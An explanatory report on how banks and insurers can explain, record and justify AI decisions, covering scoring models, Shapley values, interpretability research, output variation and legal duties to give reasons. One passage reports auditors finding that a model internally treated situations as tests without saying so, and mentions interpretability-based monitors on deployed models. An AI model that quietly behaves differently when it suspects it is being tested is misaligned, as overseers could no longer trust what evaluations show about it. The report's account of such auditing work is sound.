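# Explaining and accounting for AI decisions in financial firms

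## What a financial firm must be able to show about an AI decision

Banks, insurers and other financial firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) in core processes, meaning activities they cannot do without. These include fraud detection, lending, complaint handling, insurance claims, trading and the control of financial crime. The time available varies. A bank's fraud system has a fraction of a second to allow or block a card payment, while an online lender can take a few minutes over a loan application. A complaint about either decision may take weeks to answer, because somebody has to read the file, find out what happened and write a reply.

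A financial firm has to answer for the outcome of an AI system's output, which may be a score or a paragraph of text. The outcome is the output's effect on a customer, a transaction or a market, such as a blocked payment or a refused loan. The customer may want to know the reason, a supervisor may ask whether the system works as the firm believes it does, and an ombudsman or a court may ask whether the outcome was fair. The law sets deadlines for some of these answers.

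Time limits what the firm can do before an outcome takes effect. The shop's terminal declines the card before any employee sees the fraud score. A loan application takes minutes, so software can work out the main factors behind a score, and the lender can send a doubtful case to an underwriter, an employee who judges credit or insurance risks. Complaint handlers have several weeks, but they depend on what the system stored at the time. If the fraud system stored only the word "declined", they cannot recover the score, the inputs or the model version.

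### Four kinds of system

What a firm can show also depends on the kind of system it used. The scorecard is the oldest and simplest kind in lending. The lender gives an applicant points for a handful of facts, adds them up and lends if the total reaches a cut-off. Suppose a steady job earns 30 points, more than three years at one address earns 25, using less than half of the credit on existing cards earns 20, and the cut-off is 60. An applicant with a steady job and a settled address, whose cards are close to their limits, scores 55 and gets no loan. Anyone can check the sum and see that lower card balances would have raised it to 75. The scorecard is an interpretable model, which means a person can follow its whole calculation.

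Boosted decision trees do the same job, but their arithmetic is harder to follow. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that ends in a number. Training software builds one tree from the records of past loans, measures where its predictions were wrong, and builds another tree to correct those errors, often repeating this hundreds of times. An applicant's score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. A person can read any single tree, but card use may appear in a hundred of them, each time next to different questions about income or past arrears, so its effect on one applicant depends on the rest of the application. The same inputs still give the same score each time. The method behind these models is called gradient boosting. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial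 Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of how firms treat their customers, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all AI uses. That was more than three times the share of transformers, the family to which most language models belong.

A language model produces text in small fragments. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, then software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each step uses billions of numerical settings fixed during training. A scorecard takes a short row of named facts, but a language model takes text such as a complaint letter or a policy document, so there is no table of points to look up. Because the software usually picks fragments partly at random, the same letter can lead to two different draft replies. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the FCA's board,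 FCA executive director Sheldon Mills (2026) accepts such variation in drafting and analysis but finds it harder to justify where firms need to treat customers consistently.

An agent is a system that chooses steps and uses tools to pursue a goal, usually with a language model at its centre. To settle a disputed card payment, an agent might look up the transaction, compare it with the customer's usual spending, ask the merchant for a receipt and then issue a refund. If the refund is wrong, the mistake may have happened several steps earlier. Mills warns that firms now label older rules-based workflows "agentic" even though they have little autonomy, and reserves the word for systems that choose their own approach and tools and decide when to ask a person for help. Anyone judging a firm's "agent" should therefore find out which steps the software chose and which a programmer had set in advance.

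One decision can involve several of these systems. A language model might read an applicant's payslips and pass an income figure to a set of boosted trees, which return a score. If the firm refuses the applicant because the language model misread a payslip, even a perfect explanation of how the trees produced the score will not identify the cause.

### Explanation, general account, audit trail and justification

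People use "explainability" to mean at least four different things. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a £5,000 loan because a boosted-tree model estimates the risk of default at 31%, above the lender's limit of 25%.

An explanation is a statement of why the system produced this outcome for this applicant. In lending it often takes the form of a reason code, a short standard phrase such as "high use of existing credit". A general account describes how the model works across all applicants: the data behind it, the inputs it uses, which of them matter most on average, and where its predictions are weak. The audit trail is the stored, timestamped record of what the system received, did and produced, in order. Here it would hold the application data, the credit file, the model version, the 31%, the 25% limit and anything staff did. A justification gives grounds for believing the refusal was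 right, for instance that the repayments would have left the applicant unable to pay the rent.

A lender can have a true explanation of a decision, a correct decision, a record of the data used, or an understanding of how the model treats applicants in general, and lack the other three. Suppose the refusal letter correctly gives high use of existing credit as the main factor in the applicant's score. The refusal is still wrong if the credit agency has mixed up the applicant's records with those of someone with a similar name, and the card debt belongs to that person. If the lender has since overwritten the credit file, it cannot show what data the model received. The employee who signed the letter may also not know how the model treats other applicants.

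Another lender may have bought its model and have only the vendor's manual, which ranks credit use as the most important input overall. That ranking does not explain why a particular applicant was rejected. The applicant may use hardly any credit and have scored badly because of three recent loan applications elsewhere. In that case, a rejection letter that cited credit use would give a false reason.

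With a complete audit trail and a copy of the model, a lender can replay the decision by running the same version on the same stored inputs, which gives 31% again. This proves that nobody altered the score, but it does not show which of, say, 300 inputs pushed the score over the limit. The lender could work that out later with a separate method, and it could ask an underwriter to judge whether the refusal was right. It cannot later create a record that it failed to keep, so a firm that can produce only one of the four at the moment of decision should choose the audit trail.

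A firm can justify an AI decision without explaining how the system reached it, or whether it did so on acceptable grounds. For example, an underwriter might reread a file and conclude that the refusal was right because the applicant could not have afforded the loan. But the model may have marked the applicant down for living in a certain postcode, in which case it would also refuse a neighbour who could easily repay.

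Complaints often involve a comparison between customers, so a firm may need more than one of these to answer them. Mills observes that a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and that a useful answer is not enough if nobody can reconstruct its basis. For the refused applicant and the neighbour, the firm would need two audit trails, two explanations and some reason to think that the difference between them should matter.

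### Autonomy and automation

Staff can explain less from their own knowledge as they hand over more of the work to AI. Mills describes this with a scale of five autonomy levels, which draws on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is named for the person's role, not the machine's. The examples below come from the review.

| Level | Human role | Division of work | Example |
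|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's identity checks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The person and the system work together | An investigator and the system build a money-laundering case file |
| 3 | Consultant | The system recommends and the person guides | The system recommends loans to small businesses and underwriters guide the unusual cases |
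| 4 | Approver | The system prepares and the person authorises | The system drafts a report of suspicious activity and an analyst approves the filing |
| 5 | Observer | The system acts within set limits and the person monitors | The system resolves customer-service requests from start to finish and staff review complaints |

At level 1 an analyst makes the decision and can give reasons for it, but at level 5 nobody decides the individual case, so the firm has to rely on the limits it set beforehand and the records it kept. Mills therefore sees the main risks shifting from accuracy and over-reliance at the lower levels to consent, accountability, auditability and redress at the top. The review expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks from end to end but to keep human approval for matters such as disputed transactions and complex complaints. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, responded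 that relying on existing rules, including those that make named senior managers accountable, had been critical in helping the regulator keep pace with AI so far. Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as autonomy grows.

Level 3 is less clear than the other levels. The review's heading defines it as the system recommending and the human deciding, but in the review's lending example, underwriters guide only the "edge cases". If no underwriter looks at an ordinary application, the system is in practice making the decision. A firm that places a lending system at level 3 should be able to state what share of applications a person examines.

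Autonomy also differs from automation, which means running a task without a person. Mills illustrates this with the automatic assessment of loan applications. Suppose a lender's scorecard has for years accepted and refused applicants with no human involvement, and the lender replaces it with boosted trees. No employee's role has changed, so by Mills's reasoning the new model has little effect on autonomy. But it greatly changes what the lender can show about a decision, because each score is now a sum of several hundred numbers instead of three. A low autonomy level therefore does not mean that people make the decisions or that anyone can easily explain them.

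### How far AI has entered core processes

The widest recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covered 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. Of the financial firms surveyed, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage, which the Centre defines as scaling AI up or transforming the business with it. Only 14% regarded AI as transformational for their strategy. The sample included more fintechs (203) than traditional institutions (149), and the fintechs were more likely to be at an advanced stage (47% compared with 30%). The 30% figure is therefore the better benchmark for an established bank or insurer.

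The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that firms most often used AI for internal work such as process automation (79%), but many also used it in core processes such as customer support (74%), fraud detection (57%) and credit risk modelling (54%). These figures include pilots, so they show where firms are trying AI but overstate how often it decides a real customer's case. Likewise, 52% of firms had adopted agents, but more than half of those were only piloting them.

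The share of UK financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, and then to 86% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the regulators' caution that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, which makes the trend less certain. Participation was also voluntary, and Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) was still encouraging firms to respond in July. Firms with more AI to report may have been more willing to take part.

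Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions, according to DIGIT. Agents carried out actions within predefined rules at 46% of firms and had broad autonomy, roughly Mills's observer level, at 2%. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. These figures exclude the automated scoring that lenders have used for much longer. In 2024 the Bank of England asked about automated decisions of every kind, and firms reported some automation in 55% of their AI uses and full autonomy in 2%.

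Firms' understanding of their AI has not kept up with its spread. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partially understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed to understand it completely. Yet 81% of the firms using AI applied some explainability method, so many evidently had the tools but still did not think they fully understood their models. The most popular method, at 72%, was feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence. It helps explain the model in general but does not explain any single refusal. Shapley values, used by 64%, can divide one applicant's score among the inputs.

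The Bank attributed the gap largely to models that firms had bought from others, and the 2026 results suggest the same. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, against 24% for third-party systems. Over the same two years, the third-party share of high-materiality systems, which firms rate as having the greatest impact, rose from 35% to 53%. 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their knowledge of bought systems. A vendor's assurance can include a general account of a model and perhaps test evidence, but the vendor writes it before an applicant applies, so it cannot contain the reason for that applicant's refusal.

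## Why an AI outcome often cannot be fully explained as it occurs

Several unrelated causes may prevent a firm from explaining an outcome as it occurs, and each needs a different remedy. If a fraud system lacks the time to calculate the reasons for its decision, faster processors or a better method will solve the problem. But the bank will still not know whether the payment it has just blocked was fraudulent, because the customer has not called yet. The table below groups the main causes by remedy.

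| Cause | Would more computing remove it? | Would better records remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to calculate reasons | Yes for most scoring models, only roughly for language models | Yes, if the firm can calculate the reasons later |
| Opacity of the model | No | No |
| Different answers to the same prompt | Mostly, on servers the firm controls | No, but they preserve the answer the system gave |
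| Changing models, supplier secrecy, chains of systems | No | Mostly, except for what a supplier keeps secret |
| Facts that arrive later | No | No, and some of the facts never arrive |

### The time needed to calculate reasons

Suppose a bank's fraud model uses 30 inputs, such as the amount, the time of day and the shop's country, and gives a payment a high score. To find out which inputs raised the score, the bank can compare the payment with a reference case, such as a typical purchase by the same customer. It replaces some of the payment's values with those from the reference case and runs the model again. If the score falls when the bank replaces the shop's country, the country contributed to the high score.

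Inputs can affect a model's score in combination. A foreign shop may raise the score only when the amount is also large, so a full test has to cover every combination. With 30 inputs, each set to either its actual value or its reference value, there are 2³⁰ combinations, which require about 1.07 billion model runs. At one microsecond per run, that takes about 18 minutes. A payment system may have only 100 milliseconds, enough for 100,000 runs, which would cover every combination of at most 16 inputs.

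Extra processors help only up to a point. About 11,000 running in parallel could test 30 inputs within the 100 milliseconds. But each additional input doubles the work, so testing 40 inputs would take a single processor more than 12 days. A lender's model with 300 inputs has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Sampling avoids most of this work. The software usually estimates each input's Shapley value, which is its share of the score. This is the average change in the score when that input is switched from its reference value to its actual value, taken over all the orders in which the inputs can be switched. Instead of trying every order, the software picks some at random and averages the changes. One order takes about 30 runs, so 1,000 orders take about 30 milliseconds. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. If the effect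 of the shop's country typically varies by 5 percentage points from one order to the next, the average over 1,000 orders will be off by about 0.16 points. Halving that error takes four times as many orders, or about 120 milliseconds, which is just over the limit.

TreeSHAP is a fast method for calculating exact shares for decision trees. It works because a tree that is four questions deep uses at most four of the 30 inputs on the way to any end point, so the other inputs don't affect whether a payment arrives there. TreeSHAP divides the effect of each end point among the few inputs on its path, then adds up the results for all the trees. A model of 500 trees with 16 end points each has 8,000 paths to process. This takes tens of thousands of small steps instead of a billion model runs, and an ordinary processor finishes well within 100 milliseconds. For the same reference case, TreeSHAP produces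 the same shares as the 18-minute calculation would.

Speed alone seldom prevents a bank from explaining the decisions of boosted trees, the models that lenders and fraud teams use most. The bank does not have to calculate the reasons before the payment deadline, because customers will not ask for them within a tenth of a second. If it stores the inputs and the model version, it can calculate the reasons a minute later or overnight.

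Language models are much slower to test, because a run may take a second instead of a microsecond. If every word of a 1,000-word complaint counts as an input, testing 1,000 random orders would take a million runs, or more than 11 days. The firm could instead treat each of the complaint's 20 paragraphs as one input and sample 100 orders, which takes about half an hour. A complaint handler can wait that long, but will learn only which paragraphs affected the draft reply.

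### Models with no short, true summary

Language models are neural networks, which produce their outputs through long chains of multiplications and additions. A network's owner can print out every step, but this complete and true account of the calculation would run to billions of lines for each fragment of text. A usable explanation has to be short, so it has to leave almost everything out. A network is opaque because nobody has a reliable way to shorten the account this much and keep it true.

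Short rules can describe a scorecard exactly. For example, "Applicants whose cards are close to their limits lose 20 points" holds for every such applicant. In a neural network, high card use might lower the score of people with irregular incomes, raise it slightly for people who have repaid large debts before, and make no difference to anyone else, so every short rule about card use would have exceptions. In the worst case, a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs could treat each of the roughly one billion combinations differently, and the only exact summary would be a list of them all.

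Real networks are more orderly than that, and interpretability researchers study how these networks compute their outputs. The most ambitious plan was to break a network into understandable components and describe how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from this plan. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prefers research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical work a year earlier.

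One long-standing explanation for the difficulty is that many neurons, the small units that make up a network, appeared to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has too few to give each concept its own, an idea known as superposition. If so, researchers cannot interpret the neurons directly. They first have to train a second model that approximates the network with its concepts separated, and then study that model.

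In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", which separate a neuron's positive activity from its negative activity, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools on an older model. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where researchers set their thresholds. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished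 designs, including many that banks rent.

Even if Cammarata is right, a bank would not have an explanation of a particular refusal. As testingthewaters recounts, Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a summary can safely ignore most of the network. But in a model with a million neurons, the remaining 8% would still be 80,000 activations for every fragment of text. A complaint handler with a correct label for each would still not know how they combined to produce a letter.

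Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. At any point in its calculation, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The tool uses one language model to turn the list into a written description and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

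The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They also revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. This would be useful to a lender worried about discrimination, although finding an applicant's gender in the internal activity does not prove that it affected the decision.

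The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a plausible but false detail can survive if it does not interfere with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Simpler methods have similar limits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A firm could use such detectors to flag a suspicious output for review, but would still have to find out what caused the output.

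A convincing explanation can also be worthless. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the day. The analysis tested so many points in the brain without correcting for chance that some seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. One is feature attribution, the family that includes Shapley values. A firm that buys an explanation tool can test it in a similar way, by running it on an untrained version of its model. If the explanations look just as good, they are poor evidence of what the real model learned.

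More computing power does not make a neural network less opaque, and neither do better records, because even a perfect record of its internal activity would be unreadable. Research may reduce the problem, but firms cannot count on that happening by a particular date. Firms can already use an interpretable model for the decision and keep the network for other work, such as reading documents.

### Different answers to the same prompt

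A language model's answers vary partly because the software picks text fragments at random. Turning a setting called temperature down to zero makes the software always pick the most likely fragment, but on most services the same prompt still doesn't produce the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each value. If a computer kept only three, it would store the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose digits, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

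A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums and the order in which it adds the numbers. So the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at a busy moment than at a quiet one. Usually this doesn't change the text. But if "refuse" and "refer" are almost tied as the next word in a recommendation, a tiny difference can change which comes first, and the rest of the text depends on that word.

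Many engineers had blamed varying answers to the same prompt on parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. It also ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero on a model with 235 billion parameters (numerical settings) and got 80 different answers. The company then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this change reduced the 80 answers to one but increased the time for a test workload from 26 to 42 seconds.

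Like the batch, the number and version of the graphics processors affect a model's responses, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, because a small difference near the start can change the steps that follow. A bank that reruns a decision after its supplier has replaced the hardware may get a different answer, even if the model has not changed.

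*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a study by two IBM researchers, tested how consistently five models repeat their outputs on financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three large US banks, wrote client summaries and turned questions into database queries. The researchers ran each task 16 times per setting and counted how many outputs were identical. At a temperature of zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time on all three tasks. On the questions about annual reports, 75% of Llama-3.3-70B's outputs were identical, as were 56% of Mistral Medium's. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, the figure was 12.5% on every task.

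The evidence does not support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that large models give inconsistent outputs because of their architecture and that firms should use small models for regulated work. Only one of the models they tested had more than 100 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines got identical answers from a model almost twice as large by changing the software that ran it. Khatchadourian and Franco's measure also counts a moved comma as a different output. They calculate that even when a model gives 16 identical outputs out of 16, its true rate of identical outputs could be as low as 81%.

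A change in the decision matters more to a customer than a change in its wording. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested agents built on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, in July 2026. Each agent handled 50 invented compliance alerts and 50 invented data problems, three times each, choosing between actions such as dismissing an alert and escalating it. The agents made the same decision in 94–95% of runs. With three runs per case, as many as one case in six or seven could have had a run that ended differently. The tests used the suppliers' default settings instead of a temperature of zero, so random sampling probably contributed to the variation.

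The agents were far less consistent in how they reached their decisions. Khatchadourian compared the tools each agent used, the inputs it gave them and the results it got back, and found that all of these matched in only 45–52% of runs. In one data problem, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for how staff had fixed similar past errors. One run used a slightly different search term and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. All three runs escalated the problem. If a manager asked whether the agent had considered past cases, the correct answer would depend on the run.

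The number of runs strongly affects how consistent a system appears. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs will all agree in only 43%. If a supplier claims that its system always repeats its decisions, a firm should therefore find out how many times the supplier ran it. In Khatchadourian's own compliance tests with older models, the share of cases in which every run agreed ranged from 68% for Gemini Flash to 100% for the small Qwen model. Qwen was run eight times per case and Gemini only three, so the real gap may be wider. However, the test software recorded "investigate" whenever it could not read a decision, which may have made some models look more consistent than they were.

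A firm that runs its own servers can remove the variation due to rounding if it accepts slower answers. A firm that uses a shared service depends on its supplier to do this. Storing the original answer does not stop the variation, but it lets the firm prove what the answer was without recreating it. A borderline refusal is still hard to explain, because the true explanation may include how many other people were using the server at the time.

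### Changing models, supplier secrecy and chains of systems

A model can also change before anyone asks about an outcome it produced. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable available) and hundreds of smaller variants between late 2025 and July 2026. If a supplier replaces the model behind its service in March, a bank cannot replay a February refusal in April unless the supplier has kept the old version. An unchanged version name is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Khatchadourian points out in *DFAH-Bench* that a customer can hold every recorded setting fixed and still not know whether the supplier's computers are doing the same calculation.

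A model's behavior can also change by accident. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had produced random anomalies because of a faulty build of the program that picks each fragment of text, and that only certain batch sizes were affected. A bank using Claude at the time would have had the strange answers in its logs, but nothing showing what caused them.

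Records solve much of this if they are accurate and the supplier agrees to keep old versions or give notice of changes. Accurate records are harder to keep than they seem. In the older experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs showed a temperature of zero, the most repeatable setting, for requests to Claude. The software had never sent that setting, so the tests ran at the supplier's default. A firm should log the request its systems actually sent.

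Supplier contracts prevent most firms from inspecting the models they rent, so these firms cannot use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. They can still change the inputs and observe the outputs, which is enough to estimate Shapley values by sampling. A firm that needs more access can negotiate for it or choose an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It can then inspect the network, but will find it as hard to understand as the supplier did.

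Secrecy makes outcomes even harder to explain when one system feeds another. Suppose a bank buys a risk score for customers' phones from a security company and uses it as an input to its own fraud model. The bank blocks a payment, and TreeSHAP correctly attributes most of the fraud score to the phone's risk score. The bank can tell the customer that the phone looked risky, but not why. Only the security company knows that, and it may refuse to say for fear of helping fraudsters.

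Small uncertainties also compound when systems are chained. If a claim passes through four systems, and each gives the same output on 95% of repeat runs, the whole chain will repeat itself only about 81% of the time, assuming the systems vary independently. To find where two runs diverged, an investigator needs the output of every step, recorded under a shared case number. Mills sees greater risks to accountability where decisions depend on complex supply chains like this.

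### Facts that arrive later

When a bank blocks a payment, nobody at the bank knows whether it was fraudulent. The customer may confirm an hour later that the purchase was genuine, or may never respond. If the bank lets the payment through, the customer may take weeks to notice the charge and report fraud. A lender waits longer, since a borrower may repay for two years before defaulting.

These facts affect whether the block was right but not how the system reached its score, so the bank can in principle explain the score in full when it blocks the payment. Suppose the model puts the probability of fraud at 40% and the bank blocks every payment above 30%. If the model is accurate, 60 of every 100 payments with that score are genuine. A customer who made one of those 60 will be right to say that the bank made a mistake about that payment, even though the model worked as intended and the bank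 may have good reasons for its limit. One genuine payment does not show that the 40% estimate was wrong, so the bank can check the estimate only by waiting for the results of many similar payments.

Some of the facts needed to explain a decision never become available. A lender that refuses an applicant will not find out whether that person would have repaid, so its records contain outcomes only for the people it accepted. If the model wrongly treats self-employed applicants as bad risks, the lender will refuse them and gather no evidence of the mistake. It can gather evidence by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many repay, but it must bear the losses on those who do not.

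## Establishing who is owed an explanation, of what, and by when

A firm's first task is to list each explanation it owes, because laws differ on who is owed one, what it must contain and when it is due. A US lender that refuses an applicant has 30 days to respond and owes only a few short reasons. An EU applicant can ask how the lender used their data to reach the result. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering may have to keep that suspicion secret.

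The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026. The last column shows whether each duty applies before, around the time of, or after the decision.

| Recipient | What the firm owes | Deadline | Legal source | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US applicant refused credit | The main specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days after a complete application; 30 days after a request for reasons | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; Regulation B, § 1002.9 | Later |
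| US borrower whose account the lender closes or restricts | The same | 30 days after the action | Regulation B, § 1002.9 | Later |
| US customer refused credit or insurance because of a credit report | Notice of this, with any credit score used and its key factors | No number of days | Fair Credit Reporting Act | With the decision |
| Colorado consumer | Notice that the firm uses automated decision-making | Before use | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Before |
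| Colorado consumer after an adverse outcome | The system's role, and how to get more information, correct data and request human review | 30 days | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Later |
| EU person facing a fully automated decision | General information about its logic and likely consequences | When the firm collects the person's data | GDPR, Article 13 | Before |
| The same person, on request | Meaningful information about the logic applied to their data | One month, or up to three for complex requests | GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | Later |
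| The same person, on request | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | One month, or up to three for complex requests | GDPR, Articles 12 and 22 | Later |
| EU consumer refused credit after an automated assessment | Notice of the refusal and the automation; an explanation on request | Notice without delay; no number of days for the explanation | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18, from 20 November 2026 | At the decision, then later |
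| Firm that obtains a high-risk AI system | Instructions for interpreting its output | With the system | AI Act, Article 13, from 2 December 2027 | Before |
| EU person harmed by a decision based on high-risk AI | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No number of days | AI Act, Article 86, probably from 2 December 2027 | Later |
| UK person subject to a significant, fully automated decision | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | No number of days for the information | UK GDPR, Article 22C | Later |
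| UK or EU customer whose payment the bank refuses | Notice of the refusal and, if possible, the reasons | Earliest opportunity, and by the end of the next business day | UK Payment Services Regulations 2017; EU Payment Services Directive | At the decision or soon after |
| UK customer who complains | The firm's assessment of the complaint | Eight weeks, or usually 15 business days for payment services | FCA complaints rules | Later |
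| The firm's board and the FCA | Evidence of the outcomes customers receive | Yearly for the board; on request for the FCA | Consumer Duty | Later |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. In 1976, Congress added a duty to give reasons, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to let applicants correct mistakes. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers it. The duty covers "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit.

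The 30 days start when the lender has all the information it normally considers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender can either state its reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to reply. Someone who receives the notice on day 30 and asks on day 90 may wait until day 120 for an explanation. If a company had revenues above $1 million in the previous year, the lender must notify it within a reasonable time but owes written reasons only if the company asks in writing.

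The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just tell the applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender also cannot leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the letter has to mention the car. But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, even though it does not tell the applicant whether the residence was too short. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help, so even a lender whose model has 300 inputs need only give about four short phrases.

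If a model and an underwriter both take part in a decision, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the automated scoring but an underwriter rejects the application over irregular income, the refusal letter must give the underwriter's reason. If the score falls in a grey band and the underwriter then refuses the loan, the letter must draw on both stages. The lender needs to know which stage or stages caused each refusal.

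The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a firm relies on a credit report, and this requirement also applies to insurers. If the firm used a credit score, it must disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Listing these factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain only the score, which may be just one input to the lender's own model.

The US credit decision that leaves the least time for an explanation is whether to approve a card purchase at the till, and Regulation B generally does not treat a refusal there as adverse action.

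### Whether the CFPB's circulars on complex models still stand

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. The first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanations, which a separate method computes for a model that people cannot read directly, only approximate the model. Lenders have to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

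The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the sample forms that many lenders use. A lender cannot tick the closest reason on the form if the real one is missing. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

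The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawals. It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and, in its view, firms had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The bureau claimed that many of the withdrawn documents contained misreadings of the law, but it did not identify any error in these two. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

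The rules that the circulars interpreted remain in force. In April 2026 the CFPB published the first major changes to Regulation B since the withdrawal. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. The rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, which incorporates the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, still contains the section on notices.

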